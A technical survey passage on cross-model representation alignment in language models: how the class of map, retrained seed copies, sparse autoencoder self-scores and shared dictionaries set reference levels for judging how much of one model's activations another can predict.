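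Another remedy is to plot a learning curve by refitting the map on samples of different sizes. For ordinary least squares on Gaussian inputs, the formula makes the measured FVE a straight line in 1/(n − p − 1), whose intercept is the true value. In the example, the measured FVE would be 0.66 with 5,000 pairs and 0.75 with 10,000, and the line through these points has an intercept of 0.80. Ridge has no such simple line. Extrapolating along a curve of the wrong shape can mislead, as Maier and colleagues found for ceilings based on predicting one person's brain from others'. Without a trustworthy curve, it is safest to treat the held-out score as a lower bound on the ceiling for its class of maps, apart from sampling error in the test set. If the score is still rising at the largest sample, more data would raise it further.

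### Where the error of a rotation lies

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared several classes of maps on the same data. They used Goldfish models, small language models that each learned a single language. The nine models all have activations of width 768, so the dimension limit plays no part. The researchers fed pairs of models about 5,000 sentences and their translations and fitted the maps on four fifths of them. They then measured the squared error on the rest and how often the predicted activation was closer in angle to the correct translation's activation than to any other test sentence's. These are averages for the final layer:

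| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Linear, with a constant and a ridge penalty | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The linear map's error was 36% lower than the rotation's, but it found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a rotation preserves the angles between source activations, while a linear map can distort them to reduce squared error. The ridge penalty may also contribute, because it shrinks low-variance directions that could help tell similar sentences apart.

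The network's error was no lower than the linear map's, even though the network's ceiling is at least as high, because a hidden layer as wide as the activations can reproduce every linear map on any finite set of sentences. The amount of data or the training procedure, rather than the network's flexibility, therefore limited its performance.

Zhou and colleagues examined whether a small correction could repair the rotation by analysing its errors at layer 8 for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They calculated how many directions the errors effectively occupy, based on how evenly their squared size is spread across directions. By this measure, the target activations occupied 43 to 67 directions and the errors occupied 147 to 246. Covering 90% of the errors' squared size took 265 to 357 directions, so correcting a handful of directions would have removed little of the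 error.

The errors were also large. Their overall length was 0.79 to 0.93 times that of the target activations, so the FVE was at most 0.38 for the best pair and 0.14 for the worst. Yet at this layer the rotation from English found the correct translation for 98% of French and Chinese sentences and 92% of Arabic sentences, even with the training sentences among the candidates. A map can thus identify the right sentence almost every time while missing most of the target's variance. The missing scale factor explains part of the shortfall. If the two sets of activations had the same total size, the best factor would have raised the recovered share of the target's squared size from 0.38 to 0.47 for the best pair and from 0.14 to 0.32 for the worst.

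Between 88% and 93% of the squared error lay outside the target's ten leading directions, and 68% to 73% lay outside the leading fifty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rotation aligns the directions in which the target varies most and that the remaining mismatch is diffuse, with no simple structure for a richer map to fit. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because error spread evenly over all 768 directions would have 99% of its squared size outside the first ten and 93% outside the first fifty. The actual error was therefore somewhat concentrated in the leading directions.

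Diffuse errors can also be easy to reduce. Where the rotated source and the target are uncorrelated, a rotation still predicts variation, so the source's variance adds to the target's in the squared error. A linear map can predict the mean there instead, which may explain its much lower squared error at the final layer. Zhou and colleagues' explanation fits the retrieval results, which richer maps did not improve, better than it fits the FVE.

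### Matching one layer with several

Most studies predict each target layer from a single source layer, often the one at the same relative depth. If a target layer combines information that the source has in different layers, this pairing lowers the ceiling. Sudakov and colleagues therefore predict each target layer from a weighted average of all source layers. The weights are calculated from the source activations, so they can differ between prompts. A projection and a small network, both shared by all layers, then turn the average into a prediction.

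To isolate the effect of the layer weights, they also trained the same method with each target layer tied to the source layer at the same relative depth. They scored both versions by how often the true target activation was the one nearest to the prediction:

| Source compared with target | Same relative depth | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number of layers | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| More layers | 75.7% | 84.7% |
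| Fewer layers | 68.6% | 80.8% |

The reduction in squared error varied much more. The learned weights cut the error from 1.481 to 0.724 when mapping Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) to Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers), but only from 0.073 to 0.071 when mapping the same source to Llama-3.2-3B. Converting these raw errors to an FVE would require each target's variance.

Most target layers drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and keeping only the source layer with the largest weight lowered the retrieval scores. The evidence that the weights need to change with the prompt is weaker. In another test, Sudakov and colleagues averaged the learned weights over a set of prompts and kept them fixed. This version had the lowest squared error of all the methods on 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the version with changing weights. But it was unstable, and on the six pairs with Gemma-2-2B as the target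 its error was 1.5 to 3.6 times as high. For about half the pairs, then, combining layers reduced the squared error, and adjusting the weights to each prompt brought no further gain.

Sudakov and colleagues also tried a network with no built-in structure that received all source layers at once. It did substantially worse on retrieval than the structured versions. With only about 1,000 prompts, restricting the map raised the measured score, although it cannot have raised the ceiling for unlimited data.

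The least-squares formula gives a rough estimate of how much an extra layer must contribute to raise the measured score. Suppose a second source layer of width 2,048 is added to the earlier example, doubling p to 4,096. This removes the dimension limit for a 4,096-dimensional target, but with 10,000 training pairs the unexplained variance now grows by a factor of 1.69 instead of 1.26. The true FVE would have to rise from 0.80 to more than 0.85 for the measured score to improve. Trying many single layers and reporting the best one avoids this added error but inflates the score by chance.

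### What a richer map gives up

A rotation with a high FVE is strong evidence of similarity, because the two sets of activations must have nearly the same distances and angles, up to an overall scale. With a high linear FVE, the models can still emphasise different directions, and even have very different geometries, as long as weighted sums of source entries can reproduce the target. With a nonlinear map, the source may contain the information in a form that needs considerable further computation, which the map may do itself. In the extreme case, the map recovers the prompt and reruns the target model on it. A flexible map can also exploit relations that hold only in the kind of text used to fit it.

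The best map therefore depends on the claim. For the claim that two models arrange sentences in the same way, a linear map is too permissive, and a low Procrustes score is relevant even when different variances explain it. If the claim is that a linear probe could read the same information from either model, the linear score is the right one and the Procrustes limit is irrelevant. A nonlinear map suits the question of whether the information is present at all, but for two language models that read the same text, the answer largely follows from injectivity, without fitting a map.

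Reporting scores for several classes of maps on the same data is more informative than reporting only one. Suppose a scaled rotation scores 0.42, a linear map 0.80 and a small network 0.81. If the variances within the two models put the Procrustes limit at 0.44, most of the gap between the first two scores comes from how strongly each model varies along its directions, not from missing information. The network's small gain suggests that a nonlinear map could easily recover little of the remaining 0.20. This inference depends on how well the maps were fitted, so it needs learning curves for both the network and the linear map.

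## Retrained copies of one model as a reference

To find out how much of a model's activations another trained network could realistically predict, one can train the model again and measure how well the copies predict each other's activations. The limits on a map do not show this.

The design has three steps:

1. Train the target model's recipe several times with different random seeds.
2. Fit maps between these copies, with the same layer, texts, class of map and number of training pairs as in the comparison with the different model.
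3. Average the held-out scores over pairs of copies, and compare the source model's score with this average.

Kornblith and colleagues (2019) used retrained networks to test similarity measures, and Mehrer and colleagues (2020) examined how networks differ when only the seed varies. The ReSi benchmark, described in *From Layers to Networks* (2026), also uses retrained copies. It checks whether pairs of copies that a measure rates as similar also have similar accuracy and predictions.

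*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses the full design. The study trained ten language models on each of three objectives, changing only the initial weights within an objective. It then correlated the representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) of all 45 pairs within each objective. It also mapped where in the brain each model's RDM matched recordings, and compared how similar these maps were within and between objectives. Each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The study therefore calculated a confidence interval by repeating the analysis ten times, leaving out a different model each time.

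*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model Pythia-160M with a retrained copy and with models from several other families. For each unit of the target, they found the single most correlated unit in the source on some sentences and measured the correlation on others. The copy scored 0.30, more than any other model, and the average over all pairs was 0.27. That average is 90% of the copy's score, although it is far below the maximum of 1. The percentage overstates how well the units match, because the average was still 0.25 after a random rotation of the source's activations. Linear maps would give different scores because they can combine many units.

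### What the seed changes, and which models have copies

The seed usually determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, while the architecture, the training text and all other settings stay fixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia nine times each. The training software shuffles the documents before joining them and cutting the result into sequences, so each seed produces different sequences as well as a different order. A reference based on these models covers more sources of variation than one based on models that differ only in their initial weights.

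*The MultiBERTs* (2021) is an older collection of copies of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. Van der Wal and colleagues also list two other suites:

| Suite | Parameters per model | Runs | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110 million | 25 | Yes |
| GPT-2 copies from the Mistral project | 124 million and 355 million | 10 in total | Yes |
| PolyPythias, with the original runs | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size | Yes |
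| Llama-2-7B copies | 7 billion | 10 | No |

Retrained copies can differ noticeably in behavior. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between PolyPythias copies settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, gave more consistent results across copies.

At 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Those two runs appear in 17 of the 45 possible pairs, so they could lower the average seed-to-seed score considerably. They belong in an estimate of how much the recipe's results vary, but not in a reference for what a successful run can predict. Reporting each pair's score lets readers see how much these two runs change the average.

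### Moving a sparse autoencoder between copies

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) used nine copies of Pythia-70m to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one copy works on another. An SAE detects which features are present in an activation and rebuilds the activation from them. Without adjustment, the SAE failed on other copies. Its average fraction of variance explained (FVE) ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative in most layers. When McCann fitted a Procrustes map between the copies and applied the SAE to the rotated activations, the FVE rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

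McCann ran the same test on a toy model with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match. The rotation brought the FVE to within 0.025 of the SAE's score on the copy it was trained on. He calls this within-seed score the ceiling and concludes that copies compute the same function with the same features, up to a rotation.

His own noise check makes the SAE's success after rotation less impressive. He generated random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the toy model's activations, and the SAE reconstructed them with an FVE of 0.94 to 0.98. The rotated activations scored only 0.976 to 0.990. *Features of SAEs are universal*, his blog post about the work, uses the noise result to show how badly the SAE fails without a rotation, since it reconstructs noise better than another copy's unrotated activations.

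Noise can score this well because the FVE compares the SAE's reconstruction with the rotated activation it was given, not with the other copy's activation for the same text. The score therefore measures how well the SAE can rebuild vectors like the rotated activations. The toy model's activations have 64 entries and the SAE has 512 features, so the SAE can probably approximate most vectors with the usual mean and covariance. A Procrustes map lines up the directions in which the two copies vary most, which makes their covariances similar, and that may be enough to restore most of the score.

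A gap of 0.025 can also be large on such a compressed scale. If the within-seed score at some layer were 0.99 and noise scored 0.965, a rotated copy that scored 0.025 below the within-seed score would do no better than noise. The noise figures come from the toy model, so interpreting the range of 0.85 to 0.99 for Pythia-70m requires a similar check against noise.

A more direct test is whether the same features respond to the same text. McCann ran one copy's SAE on both copies' activations for the same text and correlated each feature's strength across token positions. On Pythia-70m, the average correlation was at most 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. Unrelated noise would score about 0, so the rotation finds real correspondences. But a feature with a correlation of 0.44 shares less than a fifth of its variance between copies. Features switch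 on only above a threshold, which may turn small errors in the activations into larger differences in the features. These correlations are still much weaker evidence for shared features than an FVE near 0.99 seems to be.

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each copy of Pythia-70m and compared their dictionaries, the directions from which the decoders rebuild activations. The best matches between dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation. This is puzzling because he found that the rotation between two copies is statistically indistinguishable from a random one. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16 with the nearest of 4,096 unrelated directions. One possible explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and their dictionaries moved little during training. Comparing each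 dictionary with its starting values would test this. SAEs retrained on a single fixed model also differ from one another, so a mismatch between dictionaries need not come from the models.

Leaving out the SAE is a simpler way to get a reference that can be compared with other cross-model scores. The FVE of a map that predicts one copy's activations from another's depends on pairing activations from the same input, and noise with the right covariance cannot raise it.

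### Why copies differ

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, divide a model's representation into signal, bias and noise. The signal is which attributes each input has, the bias comes from the architecture and training procedure, and the noise comes from learning from a limited amount of data. On this view, retrained copies of one model have the same signal and largely the same bias, so the differences between them are mostly noise. Different models also differ in bias, so the gap between the seed-to-seed score and the score for a different model roughly measures the effect of changing the architecture or training procedure.

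*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, by Umar and Laio, gives a formula for the noise in a very simple case. The networks have one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and they learn to predict y = w·x + ε, where the weights w are the same for everyone and ε is random noise. Each network trains on its own sample of n examples with d input entries. Let α = n/d, and let SNR be the variance of the weights divided by the variance of the noise. The directions that two trained networks learn then have a correlation of

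ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1

ρ = α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1

In this setting each hidden layer varies along a single direction, so a linear map between the two networks has an FVE of ρ²:

| Training examples per input entry (α) | FVE when SNR = 1 | FVE when SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Cleaner data always make the networks more alike, but adding more data can make them less alike. Agreement disappears when the number of examples equals the number of input entries, because the network then has just enough freedom to fit the noise in its sample exactly, and small errors in the data cause huge errors in the weights. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in agreement in nonlinear networks, though not to zero, and in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing some of the labels with random ones also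 made the classifiers less alike.

Good performance does not guarantee a high seed-to-seed score. With more training examples than input dimensions, linear networks trained at different signal-to-noise ratios had the same test error but different seed-to-seed agreement. One therefore has to measure the reference for each training recipe rather than infer it from accuracy.

These experiments vary more than a seed normally does, because each network has its own training sample. The pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers started from identical weights, so all their disagreement came from the data and the randomness of training. If two of the linear networks were trained on the same sample, with more examples than input entries, they would reach the same solution, and a map between them would have an FVE of 1. Larger networks can fit the same data in many ways, so their copies may differ even when trained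 on the same sample.

The amount of noise also depends on the input. Bangachev and colleagues measured the mutual nearest-neighbour score between language models and text-embedding models on common English words, taken 500 at a time in order of decreasing frequency. The score fell roughly linearly as 1/√f increased, where f is a word's frequency. This would be expected if models estimate each word's representation from its occurrences, since the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A word 100 times rarer than another would then have ten times the loss of agreement. The trend persisted when they used only words that every model encodes as a single token, and when they used only nouns, verbs or adjectives.

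The trend was found by comparing different models rather than retrained copies, so part of it may come from training sets that differ more in rare words than in common ones. But if copies follow the same pattern, a reference computed on everyday text would be too high for a comparison on medical or legal text. Computing the reference and the comparison on the same inputs avoids this problem.

Even a model with nearly perfect outputs can have activations unlike those of its copy, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. They consider models that compute the probability of a token or label y for an input x as

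p(y | x) proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a vector for each possible output. Most language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors fill all the available dimensions, then each model's final activations are an invertible linear function of the other's. A linear map between them would have an FVE of 1.

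Two models can give nearly equal probabilities even when their activations are not linearly related. The proof starts with a model in which each activation f(x) is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely output. A second model assigns the same output vectors to different outputs and moves the activations to match. Both models prefer the same output for every input, but different outputs have neighbouring vectors in each model. As the output vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of their preferred outputs, so the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. The activations don't change, and no linear map turns one set into the other. In a numerical example, making the vectors six times as long reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation,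 which would be 1 for activations related by an invertible linear map, never exceeded 0.001.

The positions of the activations depend partly on how the model ranks very unlikely outputs. The training loss gives these outputs almost no weight, so runs with different seeds can arrange the activations differently with little effect on the loss. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose final layer had only two dimensions. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This shows that models can perform about equally well with different activations. However, the outputs of the two runs also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the example doesn't show that this happens when outputs are nearly the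 same.

The theorem applies only to the final layer, and it proves that such pairs exist but not that ordinary training produces them. On small synthetic tasks with 20 seeds per width, wider networks had more similar final activations and varied less between runs. Larger models may therefore have higher seed-to-seed scores than smaller ones.

### Why another model can beat a copy

Other models can exceed the seed-to-seed score, so it is a reference rather than a ceiling. A lightly fine-tuned version of the target would normally exceed it, because it starts from the target's own weights. An independently trained source may also exceed it, even though one might expect a retrained copy to resemble the target more closely.

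Suppose that, after a map aligns them, each copy's activations are the sum of a part s that every run learns and noise e specific to that run, and that s accounts for a share R of the variance. If we treat training runs as repeated measurements, Spearman's attenuation formula gives a correlation of R between two copies, so a linear map between them has an FVE of R². A source that encoded s exactly would have a correlation of √R with the target and an FVE of R. With R = 0.80, the FVE is 0.64 for a copy and 0.80 for the noise-free source. A larger model trained on more data could beat the copy just by having less noise, provided it learned the same s.

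On these assumptions, the square root of the seed-to-seed FVE is the highest score a source can reach if it is independent of the target's peculiarities. One can test the assumptions by aligning several copies and using their average as the source. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of four copies should score 0.75 in this example, and larger averages should approach 0.80.

The square root is not a strict bound either, because what is specific to one run may not be noise. Suppose there are 100 equally important features to learn, but the model has room for only 80, and each run learns a random 80. Two copies then share 64 features on average, so one copy predicts 64/80, or 0.80, of the other's variance. A larger model that had learned all 100 would predict all of it, for an FVE of 1, which is above √0.80 ≈ 0.89.

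There is little evidence on whether other models can beat a retrained copy in practice. In the comparison by de Varda and colleagues, none of the other models beat the copy of Pythia-160M, although one had three billion parameters. But the models from other families differed from Pythia in training data or architecture, so any advantage from lower noise had to make up for a difference in bias. The comparison also matched single units, which may favour copies more than a linear map would.

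Umar and Laio provide some indirect support for the opposite possibility. They trained a linear network and a nonlinear one on the same data, and found that an input's nearest neighbour in the nonlinear network predicted its neighbours in the linear network better than the reverse, even though the nonlinear network had higher test error for most sample sizes. They did not compare the nonlinear network with a second linear network, which would be the equivalent of a copy.

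PolyPythias allows a more direct test. One could predict the representations of a Pythia-160M model from those of another 160M copy, and separately from those of a 410M model trained on the same dataset. The wider source would need more training pairs to reach its best score, so the comparison should use learning curves.

A score above the seed-to-seed reference may mean that the source model has less noise or more features than a retrained copy, so it is not necessarily an error.

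### When there are no copies

Few laboratories would train a large model ten times just to have a reference, and those that do may not publish the copies, as with the copies of Llama-2-7B. Several substitutes are available, each with its own bias.

Checkpoints saved at different points in one training run are the easiest copies to get. They leave out most of the variation between seeds but add differences in how much the model has learned, so the score can be too high or too low. In McCann's toy model, an SAE moved between steps 30,000 and 58,000 had an FVE of at most 0.90 to 0.95 without a rotation and at least 0.98 with one. In Pythia-70m, he compared step 3,000 with step 143,000. The SAE had an FVE of 0.907 on its own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. That is still lower than any of the rotated scores between fully trained copies. McCann regards this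 comparison, which covers one layer and one pair of checkpoints, as the most doubtful part of his work. Scores of this kind also have the weakness to noise described earlier.

A fine-tuned version of a model usually gives a reference score that is too high. A chat model and its base model share the same initial weights and nearly all of their training, so they also share most of their peculiarities. McCann cites earlier work in which SAEs usually transferred between base and chat models. A high score between such a pair mainly shows how little fine-tuning changed, and almost any independently trained model would look poor by comparison.

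One could also use smaller models with public copies, computing the seed-to-seed score at each of the five PolyPythias sizes with the same texts and class of map to see whether it levels off as size increases. The largest has 410 million parameters, so estimating the score for a model with seven billion means extrapolating to 17 times that size. If wider networks agree more, as in the experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, the score at 410 million parameters would be too low for the larger model.

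The most closely related model that is not a copy, such as one of similar size from the same family, may also serve as a reference. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) found that linear maps between vision models often explained more than 60% of the variance, and that they did better when the two models shared an architecture or training procedure. Related models differ in more than their seed, which tends to lower the score, but a larger or better-trained one could score higher than a copy.

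With several candidate models, one can predict the target from each, choose the best predictor on one set of inputs, and score it on another so that chance differences don't inflate the result. Apart from sampling error, this score is a lower bound on the highest score attainable with the same class of maps, and adding candidates can only bring the reference closer to that maximum.

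## Reconstructing a model from its own activations as a reference

One can also get a reference by giving the method the target model's own activations instead of the source's. This reference is uninformative if the method fits an ordinary linear map. The identity map is linear and makes no errors, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for every model, even one with random weights.

The self-score is informative when the reconstruction passes through a bottleneck that discards information. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might have to rebuild each activation from 128 active features out of 32,768, which it can't do perfectly even for the model whose activations it was trained on. A source model sent through the same bottleneck therefore loses some of its score for reasons unrelated to how well it matches the target, and the target's self-score indicates how much.

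With a linear bottleneck of r units, the best self-score is the highest score any linear map from an r-dimensional source can reach. If the target's variances along its four principal directions are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and r is 2, the best self-score is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.80. No other model can exceed 0.80 through the same two units, so a score of 0.72 would be 90% of the bound.

In principle an SAE has a similar bound, because the best 128 features for reconstructing the target's activation do at least as well as any 128 that a source selects. But finding the best 128 is computationally hard, and a trained encoder only approximates them. A better-trained system can therefore exceed an actual SAE's self-score, so the score is a reference rather than a bound.

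### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues' method, SharedSAE, trains a single dictionary of features for several language models. It works as follows:

1. Run Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on the same web text, and record their activations about 85% of the way through the layers at 4 million matched positions.
2. Use a separate encoder for each model to turn its activation into a code, a list of 32,768 non-negative numbers with one for each feature in the dictionary.
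3. Keep the same 128 features for all four models and set the rest to zero. In half of the training steps, the selection is joint: divide each code by its length, add the four codes, and take the 128 largest entries. In the other half, take the largest entries of one randomly drawn model's code.
4. Use a separate decoder for each model to rebuild its activation from its own code, and also from each of the other models' codes after rescaling them.
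5. Adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce both kinds of error.

For comparison, Ognev and colleagues also trained a dedicated SAE for each model, with the same number of features in total and per activation. These are the FVEs on held-out text, where the last row averages over the three possible sources:

| Reconstruction | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
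| Dedicated SAE | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| Shared dictionary, own code and own selection | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Shared dictionary, own code and joint selection | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.799 |
| Shared dictionary, another model's code and joint selection | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.783 | 0.749 |

The cross-model score of 0.749 is 0.251 short of perfect. Even the dedicated SAEs leave 0.169 of the variance unexplained, so about two thirds of the shortfall would exist without a second model. Sharing the dictionary adds another 0.032, and using another model's code instead of the target's own adds 0.050.

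The 0.749 depends partly on information from the target, because the target's code takes part in the joint selection and the rescaling uses the length of that code at every token. In an earlier, smaller experiment, replacing this rescaling with one learned constant per model lowered the cross-model FVE from 0.602 to 0.545. The main results don't include a cross-model FVE for selection based on the source alone.

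For each target, the scores from the three sources differ by at most 0.007. Even Gemma-3, whose activations have 1,152 dimensions, predicts the three models with 2,048 dimensions almost as well as they predict one another. The four models may contain nearly the same information at these layers, but the scores would also be close if much of the accuracy came from the joint selection, which is identical for every source.

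The same caveat applies to the comparison with a linear map. The ridge maps between raw activations had a mean FVE of 0.610. A SharedSAE dictionary trained for a shorter time reached 0.726 and did better on all twelve ordered pairs, by 0.085 to 0.179. Selecting the largest entries is a nonlinear operation, so the dictionary can exceed the ceiling for linear maps. The dictionary also receives information about the target that the linear maps do not, and it is unclear how much of its advantage this explains.

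The cross-model score also depends on training for it. When Ognev and colleagues left the cross-model errors out of the training objective in their earlier experiment, the cross-model FVE fell from 0.602 to 0.042, while reconstruction of each model from its own code barely changed. The score therefore measures how well training can align the models, much as the score of a fitted map does. Two older methods for building shared dictionaries reached 0.640 and 0.663 on the same four models.

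### How the choice of reference changes the percentage

Ognev and colleagues report another row of scores for dedicated SAEs next to the cross-model results. These scores are lower, at 0.815, 0.783, 0.795 and 0.825, with a mean of about 0.80. Dividing 0.749 by this mean gives 93%, while dividing it by 0.831 gives 90%.

Ognev and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their other results suggest that it comes from training time. They trained some of the SAEs for 8 passes through the data, and others until the validation score levelled off or they reached 64 passes. In experiments with 8 passes, they added each of the four models to a dictionary trained on the other three, and reported both the FVE and its ratio to the dedicated SAE's score. For Qwen3 these are 0.769 and 0.944, which implies a dedicated score of 0.815, matching the lower row. The same division reproduces that row for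 the other three models, so the row almost certainly comes from SAEs trained for 8 passes.

The 93% figure compares a fully trained shared dictionary with partly trained references. The dictionary scored 0.749 after 62 passes, when its score had levelled off. The like-for-like figure is 90%, and the share is also 90% after 8 passes, since 0.726 divided by 0.80 is about 0.90.

| Reference | Mean self-score | 0.749 as a share |
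|---|---|---|
| Linear map from the target to itself | 1 | 75% |
| Dedicated SAE, fully trained | 0.831 | 90% |
| Dedicated SAE, 8 passes | 0.80 | 93% |
| Shared dictionary with the target's own code | 0.799 | 94% |

The 94% figure reflects only the loss from switching codes within a finished dictionary. The 90% figure also includes the loss from making the dictionary shared, so it is better for deciding whether to replace separate SAEs. Neither figure is suitable for comparing the dictionary with a linear map. The linear map's own reference is 1, so normalising would leave its score of 0.610 at 61% but raise the dictionary's from 0.726 to 90%, making the gap look far larger than it is.

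The fully trained reference is fairly stable. Retraining the Qwen3 SAE from another seed changed its score by 0.001, and a better learning-rate schedule would add about 0.005. Three of the four SAEs were still improving slightly at the 64-pass limit, but had gained at most 0.005 since the 32nd pass. Errors of this size would change the 90% figure by about one percentage point.

An undertrained reference is easier to beat. With its own code, Llama-3.2 scores 0.794 in the fully trained shared dictionary. Its dedicated SAE scores 0.783 after 8 passes and 0.807 when fully trained. The abstract gives the shared dictionary's score as 96.6% of the dedicated SAEs' score, while a later table gives 0.999 for the same dictionary. The average ratio to the 8-pass SAEs' scores is 0.999, so the choice of reference alone explains the discrepancy.

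Ognev and colleagues later added three new models to the finished four-model dictionary. One scored 0.97 times its dedicated SAE, but the other two scored 1.006 and 1.010 times theirs, perhaps again because the dedicated SAEs were undertrained. If longer training improved the dedicated SAE for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B as much as it improved the base model's, that model's ratio would fall from 1.006 to about 0.98. However, the added encoder and decoder had also trained for only 8 passes, so they might have improved with longer training too.

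A shared dictionary can outperform the reference SAE even when the reference is fully trained. Ognev and colleagues created artificial data from 512 known concepts for three simulated models of different widths. Their shared dictionary recovered the concepts better than separate SAEs did, especially for the narrowest model. A dictionary trained on several models may therefore capture structure that an SAE trained on only one misses.

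### How often the same feature comes back

Many researchers care less about total reconstruction than about whether two models have the same individual features. The natural reference for this is the fraction of features that two SAEs trained on the same model have in common, which is often surprisingly low.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, they paired features one-to-one across SAEs to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with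 32,768 features on Pythia-160M.

An automated pipeline could accurately describe many of the unshared features, which suggests that any single SAE misses some interpretable features.

The rate depends heavily on how the SAE was built. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in SAEs with more features or more active features per activation, and more overlap after longer training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and called a feature stable if the SAEs from both other seeds contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. With 64 active features per activation, 64% of features were stable, but with 256 only 3% were, partly because most features in the SAEs with 256 almost never fired.

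In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights, also using Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at the lowest number of active features, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features in use. They suspect that much of the benefit came from having a smaller dictionary.

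| Study | Model and SAE | Must match | Same-model rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 64 active features | Decoder, in both other seeds | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 256 active features | Decoder, in both other seeds | 3% |
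| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, no weight penalty | Encoder and decoder | Under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, weight penalty | Encoder and decoder | About 35% |

There is thus no standard same-model rate, even for a particular model. One has to measure the rate with the same SAE design, training data and matching rule as the cross-model comparison.

A good reconstruction score does not guarantee that features will match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with an SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the full-data level with 5 million activations, but only 2% of features met the strict matching criterion. With 50 million, 29% did. For another type of SAE, the paper gives three matched pairs as examples, and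 in two of them the features had the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so the match rates for different seeds may be even lower.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the features of a small-data and a full-data SAE converge as data increase, under four conditions. Both SAEs must have the same training objective, the average loss on the sample must approach the true average, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, apart from their order. More data can help with the second and third conditions but not the fourth, which depends on the activations and the SAE's design.

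### Reading a cross-model match rate

Suppose that 24% of one model's features have a match in another model, and 30% have a match in a second SAE trained on the first model. The cross-model rate is then 80% of the same-model rate. Since 70% of features have no match even when the model stays the same, the 76% with no match in the other model is a poor measure of how the models differ.

The same-model and cross-model rates must use the same measure. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B is based on cosines between feature vectors. It would be the wrong reference for most cross-model studies, because cosines between two different models' feature vectors are meaningless without a map between their activations. Researchers usually match features across models by how strongly they fire on the same tokens, so the same-model rate needs to be based on firing too.

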